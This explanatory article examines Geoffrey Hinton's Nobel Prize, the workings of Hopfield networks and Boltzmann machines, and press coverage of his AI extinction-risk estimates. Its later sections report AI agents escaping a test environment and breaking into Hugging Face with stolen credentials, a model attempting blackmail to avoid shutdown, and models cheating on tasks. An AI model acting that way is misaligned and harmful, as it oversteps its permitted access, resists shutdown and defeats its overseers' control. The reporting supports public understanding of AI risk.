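# The Guardian's reporting on Geoffrey Hinton since 2024: the Nobel Prize, extinction-risk estimates and criticism of companies and governments

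## Geoffrey Hinton and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and one of the people most responsible for the neural networks behind today's artificial intelligence (AI). A neural network is a program made up of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Newspapers often call Hinton the "godfather of AI". Since 2023 he has been among the best-known scientists warning that AI could escape human control. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, covered the prize, reported his estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in December 2024, and has continued to report his warnings.

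Born in London in 1947, Hinton took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge and a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh. He moved to San Diego in 1978, to Carnegie Mellon University in 1982 and to Toronto in 1987, according to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*. For much of that time, most AI researchers expected progress to come from programming explicit rules and thought neural networks were a waste of effort. Opinion shifted after 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that identified objects in photographs far more reliably than earlier programs. Hinton began working part-time at Google in 2013. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

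In May 2023 he resigned from Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he had told the New York Times he regretted his life's work because he could not see how to keep "bad actors" from misusing it, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would otherwise have done it. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* reproduces a post in which Hinton denied leaving to criticise the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google.

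### The award and its coverage

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the physics prize to Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton University "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". They shared 11 million Swedish kronor equally, according to the academy's *Press release* (2024). Hinton became the second person to hold both a Nobel and a Turing Award. The first was Herbert Simon, who won the economics Nobel in 1978, according to *AI is having its Nobel moment*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

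The Guardian's report, by its science editor Ian Sample, covered the prize alongside Hinton's later warnings, as did most of the general press. The Associated Press put both into its opening sentence, saying that machine learning was revolutionising work and life but "also creates new threats for humanity". The Jamaica Gleaner ran that report the next morning as *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win Nobel Prize in physics* (2024). MIT Technology Review went further with its headline, *Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and figurehead of doomerism, wins Nobel Prize* (2024). For the Independent, Griffin (2024), in *Nobel Prize in Physics awarded to ‘godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton*, also led with the warning that AI could wipe out humanity, but noted further down that the prize made no reference to it. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have taken the award for an endorsement of the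 warnings. The physics press had the opposite emphasis. Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) was almost entirely about the networks, with a short paragraph on Hinton's fears near the end.

Hinton raised the danger of AI on the day the prize was announced. Speaking by telephone from California to the announcement in Stockholm, he compared the coming effect of AI with that of the Industrial Revolution and added that people have no experience of dealing with things smarter than themselves. Physics World also reported that he distinguished between guilt over doing something you knew was wrong and regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances but which may turn out badly. He said his regret was of the second kind.

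Hinton's most noticed remark came later that day, at an online press conference held by the University of Toronto. After thanking his mentors and his students, who had gone on to do great things, he said, "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." He meant Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In November 2023 Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman as chief executive. Hetzner (2024) recalled in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud* that Altman was back within days and that Sutskever soon regretted his part in the dismissal.

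Asked to explain, Hinton said that OpenAI had set out to develop AI better than humans and make sure it was safe, but that Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". In a statement quoted by ABC News, OpenAI replied that it was proud of delivering "the most capable and safest AI systems". *In his words*, the University of Toronto's digest of the press conference, quotes Hinton's thanks to his students but omits the sentence about Altman.

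Hours earlier, in a call with the Nobel Prize's website published as Smith's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton had already named OpenAI as a company that should not be able to put safety research "on the back burner". His later remark was therefore not just a slip caused by lack of sleep. In the call, he said everybody knows that the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, and that what is missing is political will. He knew of no similar remedy for the threat of AI taking over, so he wanted far more research on control and wanted governments to make large companies pay for it. According to the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*, he also told the Globe and Mail that AI would do "tremendous good", especially in health care, and that for this reason nobody would ever stop its development.

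### How the prized networks work

The Academy honoured two inventions of the 1980s above all, the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine. The second grew out of the first.

Hopfield, a physicist, published his network in 1982 as a model of memory. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and every pair of units *i* and *j* has a connection with a weight *w<sub>ij</sub>*, positive if the two tend to be on together and negative if they do not. The units update one at a time, in random order. A unit adds up the weights of its connections to all the units that are currently on, then switches on if the total is above zero and off otherwise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) gives the quantity that makes sense of this procedure, the energy of the whole network:

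E = −Σ<sub>i<j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>i</sub> s<sub>j</sub>

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the state of unit *i*, so each pair of units that are both on adds the negative of its weight to E. No update can raise E, so the network changes until it reaches a state where switching any single unit would not lower E. A designer who chooses the weights well can make such states match the patterns to be stored.

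To store the pattern 1110 in a network of four units, a simple rule sets the weight between two units to +1 if they agree in the pattern and −1 if they disagree. If the network then starts from a damaged copy, 1100, the third unit has connections of +1 to two units that are on, a total of 2, so it switches on. This restores the pattern and lowers the energy from −1 to −3. The other three units don't change when they are updated. A Hopfield network stores all its patterns in one set of weights and can retrieve a whole pattern from a fragment, whereas an ordinary computer fetches each item from its own address.

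Hinton did not train as a physicist, but his collaborator Terrence Sejnowski had taken a doctorate under Hopfield. Between 1983 and 1985 they and their colleagues made the network random. A Hopfield network only ever goes downhill, so it stops in whichever valley is nearest. In a Boltzmann machine the units sometimes switch in the direction that raises the energy, and over a long run the machine visits every state. The probability of finding it in a particular state *s* is proportional to an expression from nineteenth-century statistical physics:

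P(s) ∝ exp(−E/T)

T is a made-up temperature that sets how much randomness there is. The full energy formula also includes a bias for each unit, a number that makes the unit more or less likely to be on regardless of the others. With two units, a connection weight of 1, no biases and T = 1, there are four possible states:

| State of the two units | Energy E | exp(−E/T) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
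| both off | 0 | 1 | 1/(e + 3) ≈ 0.175 |
| only the first on | 0 | 1 | 1/(e + 3) ≈ 0.175 |
| only the second on | 0 | 1 | 1/(e + 3) ≈ 0.175 |
| both on | −1 | e ≈ 2.718 | e/(e + 3) ≈ 0.475 |

The positive weight makes "both on" the most likely state. Its probability rises to about 0.71 at T = 0.5 and approaches 1 as T approaches zero. In that limit, the network follows the same strict downhill rule as a Hopfield network.

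The machine learns by changing its weights until it produces patterns about as often as they occur in a set of examples. For each connection, the procedure compares how often the two units are on together in the data with how often this happens when the machine runs freely, then changes the weight in proportion to the difference. If both units are on in 80% of the examples, the difference for the small machine above is 0.80 − 0.475 = 0.325. Adding that to the weight gives 1.325 and raises the probability of "both on" to about 0.56. If the other three states are equally common in the data, the changes stop when the weight reaches about 2.48, where the machine also has both units on 80% of the time.

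Realistic Boltzmann machines also have hidden units, which don't directly represent anything in the data but can capture patterns across many visible units at once. A machine trained on several handwritten 3s can generate new ones. Training is slow because every adjustment requires two long simulations, one with the visible units fixed to the data and one without. The Academy conceded that the Boltzmann machine was at first "of limited use".

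Its connection with ChatGPT is therefore indirect. Today's networks send signals one way, from an input layer through hidden layers to an output, and engineers train them by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the output and changes every weight slightly to reduce it. Hinton helped establish that method too, in a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, though others had already applied similar methods to related problems. Backpropagation worked poorly in networks with many layers until the 2000s, when Hinton used a simplified Boltzmann machine, with no connections between units of the same kind, to set roughly correct weights one layer at a time. Faster chips made this step unnecessary within a few years. Graham Taylor, a former student of Hinton's, said in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024)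 that it was "arguable" whether the chips would have come along anyway, but that the excitement had drawn in new students and ideas.

### Whether it is physics

Some physicists were dismayed by the choice. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, found it "hard to see that this is a physics discovery" and guessed that the Nobel had been "hit by AI hype". Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist in Munich, considered the work computer science and regretted that physics had lost its one day a year of public attention. Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* included both complaints and replies from physicists who welcomed the choice. Giorgio Parisi, a 2021 laureate, thought the prize should keep expanding into areas that were not part of physics in the past.

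The Academy had two reasons for awarding the prize in physics. First, the mathematics came from physics. Each unit in a Hopfield network computes a sum with the same form as the field that aligns atoms in a magnet, and physicists were already using the network's energy formula for magnetic materials. Second, neural networks had become a standard tool of physics, for instance in the analysis behind the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. The second reason is weak on its own, since physicists depend just as heavily on ordinary computers.

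The first argument is strong for Hopfield. Szell, Ma and Sinatra (2024) backed it with data in *NERDS clarify AI's Physics Nobel*. An earlier citation analysis by two of them had placed Hopfield's 1982 article among 3.2 million papers published outside physics journals but indistinguishable, by their citations, from papers inside them. ChaosBook's *This is not physics!* (2024), a physicist's blog post, pointed out more bluntly that Hopfield, supposedly a computer scientist, had been president of the American Physical Society.

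Hinton's work is less clearly physics. He told reporters that he had given up the subject after his first year at university because he could not do the mathematics. But the Boltzmann machine uses the methods of statistical physics, so it counts as physics if methods define a discipline, as the Princeton researcher Francesca Mignacco suggested to Physics Today. An artificial network is harder to classify as physics if the discipline is defined as the study of the natural world. Backpropagation, the part of Hinton's work that matters most to current AI, draws little on physics under either definition.

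### What the prize says about extinction risk

The Academy judged methods of machine learning, not whether AI might destroy humanity. Its documents neither support nor undermine the 10% to 20% chance that Hinton is now widely quoted as giving. In the closing lines of the scientific background, the committee wrote that the technology's effects depend on how humans choose to use it, but Hinton's gravest worry is that humans may lose the ability to choose.

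The prize is good evidence that Hinton understands how neural networks learn, which is relevant to part of his argument. In an interview recorded in Stockholm that December, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he explained that people write the program that tells a network how to learn, but nobody programs the finished system, which gets its structure from data. Few specialists would dispute that. His argument about human extinction depends on further premises, namely that such systems will become more capable than people, that they will seek control, and that people will fail to prevent it. Work on Boltzmann machines does not settle any of these. Specialists can also disagree about which dangers to worry about. Bernhard Mehlig of the University of Gothenburg, who devoted much of a textbook to Hopfield's and Hinton's work, told Physics Today that talk of computers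 taking over leads people to take present dangers such as faked images less seriously. His objection is about emphasis and does not show that the risk is small.

Hinton's record of predictions might matter more than the medal. He persisted with neural networks for decades while most of his field told him they would never work, and he was right. But he has also been confidently wrong, including about the prize-winning work. He and Sejnowski were so sure the Boltzmann machine was how the brain learns that they expected a Nobel in medicine, and they agreed to split the money if only one of them won. Sejnowski declined his half in 2024, so Hinton used it to set up a prize for young researchers in Sejnowski's name. Hinton also said in Stockholm that he had always thought AI more intelligent than people was a long way off, and that he wished he had worried about it sooner.

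When Smith asked what difference the prize would make, Hinton said he hoped it would make him more credible when he says that language models "really do understand what they're saying". Many linguists reject that claim, which is separate from the question of extinction. He called it crazy to be certain either way about whether AI will take over, and said, "We really don't know." His audience had grown by December. Strangers were asking him for selfies, and an attendant on a flight to Toronto had announced over the intercom that he was on board, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton*.

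## The December 2024 report and the 10% to 20% estimate

BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, Today, has guest editors between Christmas and New Year. Sir Sajid Javid, a former Conservative chancellor, edited the 27 December edition, and the BBC (2024) announced that he would explore the benefits and risks of AI. Hinton was among the guests, and the Guardian reported the interview the same day.

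In the short exchange that made news, the presenter asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about an AI apocalypse and the one-in-ten chance of it happening. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he replied. Javid said, "you're going up", and Hinton answered, "If anything". The English wording comes from *‘Godfather of AI’ issues new warning to humanity*, a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) has the same exchange in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), but expands "If anything" into a full sentence meaning that if the figure was changing at all, it was going up.

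The Guardian wrote in its headline that Hinton "shortens odds" of AI wiping out humanity over the next 30 years, meaning that he now thought it more likely. The interview only partly supports this. The top of his 10% to 20% range was double the old figure of 10%, and by saying "If anything" he accepted that the direction was upwards. He also said the technology was developing "much faster" than he had expected. But when the presenter asked him directly whether his view had changed, he answered "Not really", and he had already given the same range in a talk earlier that year. The older figure, as Phoenix describes it, was also for catastrophic consequences, which need not mean extinction.

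Other outlets went further than the Guardian. Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) described Hinton as "upping" his prediction. *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns of 10–20% Risk of Human Extinction* (2024), from the Indian broadcaster DY365, expanded his two-word reply into the quotation "If anything, the odds have increased." A more accurate headline would have said that Hinton was keeping roughly the same estimate and leaning upwards.

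### Can people control something more intelligent?

Hinton supported the estimate by arguing that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The only one he could think of was a baby and its mother, and evolution "put a lot of work into" making that possible, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations*. He then asked listeners to imagine themselves beside a three-year-old, a comparison in which AI is the adult and people are the three-year-olds. He had made the same point about control, with the same exception, in his Stockholm interview three weeks earlier.

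Hinton's argument is incomplete because losing control of AI does not by itself mean extinction. A more intelligent machine might leave people alone or look after them. His claim that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones is also weak, since ministers often direct scientists more intelligent than they are, and owners dismiss more intelligent engineers. Hinton's best defence is the size of the difference in intelligence. A minister and a scientist are nearly equals and live under the same laws, whereas a three-year-old cannot check what an adult says and will usually hand over whatever the adult wants.

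The case of the mother and baby shows that a weaker party can get its way if the stronger one has the right motives. A baby's crying works because the mother already cares. Hinton later drew this lesson himself. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that attempts to keep humans "dominant" over AI would fail, Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* reports. He suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct instead, though nobody knows how to do that reliably.

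Yann LeCun, who worked under Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s and shared the Turing Award with him, disputes an earlier step in the argument. In an interview with Time magazine in February 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he called it a fallacy that a system will want to take control because it is intelligent. He said this is false even among humans, since the cleverest people are generally not the ones who seek power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate because they descend from social animals for whom rank meant survival and offspring. Machines have no such ancestry, they wrote, and their designers choose their goals. If LeCun is right, the three-year-old comparison is misleading, because the adult in it has human desires.

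Hinton replies that a machine does not need an inherited wish for power. In September 2026 he argued that an AI system might work out subgoals, or steps towards the goal it has been given, that could make it "want to get rid of people" even if nobody intended harm. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, also quotes him as saying that the systems' main concern at present is achieving their goals, not human well-being. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had put the same objection to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019, arguing that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun answered that only an incompetent designer would leave safeguards out of the robot's goals, and that engineers could add more whenever they saw bad behaviour.

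LeCun and Hinton therefore disagree mainly about engineering. LeCun expects designers to specify safe goals and correct their mistakes in time. Hinton doubts that they can do this with a system that is better than they are at anticipating corrections. Events in 2026 count somewhat against LeCun's confidence. In one that Hinton likes to cite, AI agents (systems that can take actions as well as answer questions) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their designers had not asked them to do this. The incident is evidence that unwanted subgoals arise in practice, but not that such agents would want to harm people or that engineers could never fix the problem.

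### Where the number comes from

None of this produces a figure of 10% to 20%, and Hinton has never claimed to have calculated one. He gave his fullest explanation in the talk earlier in 2024. "I actually think the risk is more than 50 percent," he said of the existential threat. He added that he does not usually give that number because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10% to 20% seemed plausible once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes the "more than 50 percent" remark among other researchers' estimates. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work).

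Hinton's estimate of the extinction risk was above 50% based on his own reasoning alone. His estimate after giving weight to others' views was 10% to 20%, which is the figure newspapers print.

Adjusting in this way is often sensible, because when several competent people have looked at the same question and disagree, each has some reason to think the others noticed something they missed. But it assumes that the others are roughly as good at judging the question and that their mistakes are at least partly independent. AI researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, and "everybody I know" is not a random sample, so twenty matching opinions may be much weaker evidence than twenty independent ones.

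The result depends heavily on the weights. If Hinton's own estimate is 50% and everybody else's is 1%, he would have to give his own view a weight of about 18% in an ordinary weighted average to get 10%, and about 39% to get 20%. The method of averaging also matters. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but many forecasters prefer to multiply the odds and take the square root. Odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 99 then combine to about 1 to 10, or 9%. Hinton did not mention weights or a formula, and he probably used neither.

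Adjusted estimates also cause problems for anyone combining several experts' views, who needs each expert's personal estimate. If each expert has already moved towards the others, an average of the published numbers counts the common opinion several times and gives dissent almost no weight. Anyone who includes Hinton in such an average at 15% is treating him as a moderate, although his own reasoning led him to a figure above 50%.

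His colleagues' estimates vary widely. The supplement quotes estimates of around 20% from Yoshua Bengio in 2023, 70% from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and above 80% from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Yudkowsky and Soares chose these quotations to show that alarm is widespread, so the quotations are not a fair sample, but the supplement also cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading AI conferences. In that survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. Estimates also depend heavily on the exact question. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in the same period, by any route.

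Yudkowsky and Soares object to single numbers of this kind, even though they use them. One person may give a high figure because they think catastrophe can't be prevented, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. Those two people would recommend quite different things. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, objected more bluntly in September 2026, attacking Hinton's figure as unscientific.

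Hinton largely concedes that last point. In an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% but said "these numbers are all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. In April 2025 he told the American broadcaster CBS that his 10% to 20% was a "wild guess", Fortune reported. He was confident only that the right number was between 1% and 99%. His description seems fair, since the estimate is good evidence that a leading expert takes the danger seriously but does little to establish whether the chance is 5%, 15% or 40%.

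### Newsnight and the Anthropic warnings

In September 2026, estimates like Hinton's reached a much larger public. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him, putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and saying the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

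Many people took Hubinger's statement for a blunder or marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon denied that it was a stunt and wrote that executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press but express fear in private. Other specialists took his side. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios pointed out that researchers may use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty, but people outside the laboratories hear it differently, since hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

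On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he agreed that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. The English quotation comes from The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). The fullest account is in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), which repeats Business Insider's reporting and says, in Chinese translation, that Hinton called it silly to put the chance at only 1%. It attributes the 10% claim to Coxon, but Axios and The News International attribute it to Hubinger.

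Hinton had accepted somebody else's round number as reasonable. He did not say it was his own, and it is compatible with both his personal and his adjusted estimate from 2024. The reporting again went beyond what he said. The News International wrote that he had endorsed a probability of over 10%, and Phoenix's October article repeats this.

He also said on Newsnight that his timeline had shortened. It was once 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and is now perhaps ten or even less. He more likely meant the time until AI is smarter than people, though Phoenix presents it as the period in which the catastrophe could happen. In the CBS interview of April 2025 he had said there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less", and PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* makes clear that "it" was superintelligence. His older figure of 30 to 50 years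 was also for its arrival. The quoted words from Newsnight do not settle which he meant. The decade attached to the 10% estimate came from Derbyshire's question.

Six weeks later he seemed to contradict himself. On 21 October 2026 the Spanish newspaper El País published an article from the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, under a headline in which he denies being a "doomer" and puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 1%. The English version is *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026). The headline of the Spanish version, *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (El País, 2026), has the same figure, so it isn't an error in the English translation. The reporter may have misheard or dropped a condition such as "even if there were only a 1% chance". Hinton may have meant a narrower event or a shorter period. He may also have changed his mind, but this is hard to believe,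 since only days earlier Phoenix had summarised a new Guardian interview in which he repeated 10% to 20%. The conflict is unresolved, and one headline is not enough to replace an estimate he has given for more than two years.

### The estimates and the yearly risk

Reports of Hinton's estimates often leave out what the number refers to. In 2023 he was reluctant to give a number. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton*, he joked to CBS that March, "It's somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent," before settling on "not inconceivable". That May he told The Spectator there was "a significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity, but declined to give a figure.

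| Date and occasion | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | "not inconceivable" | extinction | none |
| May 2023, The Spectator | "a significant chance" | extinction | none |
| 2023 | about 10% | catastrophe | none |
| 2024, talk | above 50% (personal); 10% to 20% (adjusted) | "existential threat" | none |
| 27 December 2024, Today | 10% to 20% | extinction | 30 years |
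| April 2025, CBS | 10% to 20% | AI takeover | none |
| August 2025, Ai4 | 10% to 20% | extinction | none |
| 9 September 2026, Newsnight | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | extinction | 10 years, from the question |
| October 2026, Guardian interview | 10% to 20% | extinction | coming decades |
| 21 October 2026, El País | 1% (disputed) | AI "will destroy us" | none |

The percentage hardly moves after 2024, but the event and the period do. A takeover would not have to kill anybody, so 10% to 20% for takeover is a milder claim than 10% to 20% for extinction. The period matters just as much. If the risk is the same every year, a total probability P over n years corresponds to a yearly risk r of

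r = 1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/n</sup>

This gives a yearly risk of about 0.35% for 10% over 30 years, about 0.74% for 20% over 30 years, and about 1.05% for 10% over 10 years. Someone who said 10% over 30 years in 2024 and 10% over 10 years in 2026 would have tripled their estimate of the yearly risk without changing the percentage. Compared with the top of Hinton's 2024 range, the increase is only about 40%. A yearly risk of 1.05% would add up to 27% over 30 years.

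Assuming a constant risk is convenient but unrealistic. Hinton worries about machines more intelligent than people, so on his account most of the danger begins when they arrive. Suppose that in 2024 he had expected them in 20 years and thought there was no risk until then. All of his 10% over 30 years would have fallen in the final ten years, at 1.05% a year. A 10% risk over the next decade implies the same rate if the machines arrive now. On these assumptions, the Newsnight answer means that the danger is closer, not that Hinton thinks such machines are more dangerous than he did before.

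## The October 2026 interview: Jensen Huang, Donald Trump and "alien beings"

Two weeks after Newsnight, Jensen Huang attacked Hinton's forecasts on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast. Hinton replied in an interview with Leyland Cecco in Toronto, which the Guardian published on 13 October 2026. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), written for the technology site The Next Web, describes the interview in detail.

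### Huang's criticism and Hinton's record

Klein had asked Huang about Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate. Huang answered that the figure was "not grounded on science" or on research, and that it was not scientific just because a scientist had said it. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he called such predictions "hurtful", since they might scare young people out of going to college, and said the record of AI "doomers" was "literally horrible". He said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong."

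The two men may have meant different events. Scribner describes the estimate as the chance of societal collapse, while Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. In July 2025, Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton whether he meant a 20% chance that AI "devours all of us", and Hinton said yes.

Huang had made a similar attack at the All-In Summit earlier in September. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that he listed failed forecasts there: that AI would replace all radiologists within five years, that it would write 90% of code within six to twelve months, and that half of entry-level jobs would soon disappear. Of these, Hinton made only the forecast about radiologists.

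Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years was badly wrong. Huang says the world now needs more of them than ever. According to Digital Watch, Hinton admitted in July 2025 that he had been "wrong by about a factor of three", which would move the date to about 2031, and partly blamed the medical profession's conservatism. That explanation is plausible, but it means he misjudged how quickly hospitals would adopt the technology, and forecasts about AI's effects usually depend on that kind of judgement.

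He has also been wrong in the opposite direction, because he long assumed that AI more intelligent than people was decades away. But some of his predictions have come true, so Huang's "all" is false. In the July 2025 conversation Thompson raised *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models broke down on harder versions of logic puzzles. Many readers took this as a sign of built-in limits. Hinton thought they were drawing "entirely the wrong lesson", because people also give up on problems that are too hard for them. He expected the models to get better at reasoning, and they have.

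The extinction-risk estimate itself has not failed either. If the risk is 10% over 30 years and the same every year, the chance of surviving the first two years is

0.9<sup>2/30</sup> ≈ 0.993

Someone who thinks the risk is zero would put that chance at 1. Surviving those two years therefore favours the zero-risk view by a factor of only about 1.007, which is almost no evidence. For the same reason, Hinton cannot point to a track record for this type of forecast. Huang is right that the 10% figure has no scientific derivation, but Hinton has said so himself, most recently on CNN six weeks before Huang's interview. The lack of a derivation is also not scientific evidence that the risk is zero.

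### The bus comparison

Hinton told Cecco that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If somebody told you a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus."

A simple calculation shows why this is persuasive. Let *p* be the probability of a crash, *H* the harm it would do and *C* the cost of waiting for another bus. Waiting is the better choice if the expected harm is greater than the cost:

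pH > C, or p > C/H

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a wait, a passenger should stay off whenever the probability of a crash is above 0.01%, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is 20%, 10% or 1%. A rough number can be good enough to act on, and Huang's complaint that the number is unscientific does not refute an argument for caution.

But the comparison assumes that the warning is roughly right. If the real chance of a crash is one in a million, the passenger should get on the bus. A bus company could work out that chance from accident records, but nobody has records of what happens after people build superintelligence. Making *H* enormous doesn't solve this problem, because almost any guess at the probability would then justify almost any sacrifice. Hinton still needs his argument about control to show that the probability isn't tiny.

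The losses from avoiding the risk are also harder to estimate for AI than for a bus. Hinton expects great benefits in medicine, so a permanent halt would sacrifice a lot, but a few months of extra testing would not. Someone who accepts the 10% estimate could therefore support the tests and oppose the halt. A passenger can also avoid the crash by acting alone, while a company or country that stops developing AI is still exposed to what others build.

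"If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton added. This point is stronger than the one about the bus, because engineers normally make technology safe by studying its failures, and they could not study a failure that left nobody in control.

Huang accepts part of this reasoning. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he told Klein that if laboratories insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". Hinton and Huang therefore agree that nobody should release uncontrollable AI, but disagree about whether companies are close to building it.

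### "Alien beings" and the couple of years

"Now we're creating alien beings," Hinton told Cecco, adding that "we only have a couple of years to adapt to that." The phrase was at least 15 months old. His session with Thompson on 9 July 2025 was titled *Are we creating alien beings?*, and he has also given a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the title *Living with Alien Beings*. In the talk's undated abstract, Hinton says he will discuss the risk that AI will take over and why the public is not more scared of it.

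He means that AI systems are minds of an unfamiliar kind. In the abstract he rejects as "crazy" the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", programs that merely repeat statistical patterns in text. He also rejects the idea that AI cannot have subjective experience, emotions or genuine desires. His view that it can is one of his most disputed, but his warning does not depend on it, because a program can break into a computer without feeling anything.

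The difference he stressed to Thompson is less controversial. Engineers can run many identical copies of a neural network and give each one different data. Each copy computes how its data should change the connection strengths. Engineers then combine these changes and apply them to every copy, so each one learns from all the data. People can share what they know only by talking or writing, which is far slower.

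The comparison is misleading in one respect, because language models, unlike aliens, learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Hinton himself described a model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, and said it had learned to do so "by absorbing a lot of text from the internet".

Hinton hopes that if training can produce bad behaviour, it might also produce good behaviour. The Chinese financial portal CFi reports that he thinks making AI smarter or suppressing its bad tendencies is not enough, and wants developers to find out how to make it truly benevolent. He thinks countries could share what they learn because none of them wants AI to escape control anywhere. This may be too hopeful, because methods that make AI better behaved often also make it more useful, so governments may prefer to keep them to themselves.

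The "couple of years" is the time left to adapt, not the time until extinction. It is shorter than the ten years or less he mentioned on Newsnight, but it fits his remark to Thompson that he feared Ray Kurzweil might be right to expect superintelligence by 2029. His mistake about radiologists is a good reason to treat the figure loosely, and two years would become six if multiplied by three.

### The attack on Hugging Face

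Hinton told Cecco that rogue AI agents communicating with one another sounded like science fiction a few years ago, but "it's all happened". According to Constantin, the Guardian connected this with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, broke out of the closed test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to get into Hugging Face's systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* links the attack to AI systems' tendency to cheat to complete tasks, which seems particularly strong in GPT-5.6 Sol.

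The break-in supports Hinton's warning about unwanted subgoals. The agents also coordinated the attack, and one of the world's leading AI companies failed to contain them. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists similar cases disclosed later by Anthropic and Google, whose models each hacked three organisations during tests, and by Meta, whose model hacked one. The Center for AI Safety warned that strengthening computer security enough to contain AI reliably will probably take years, while AI is improving much faster.

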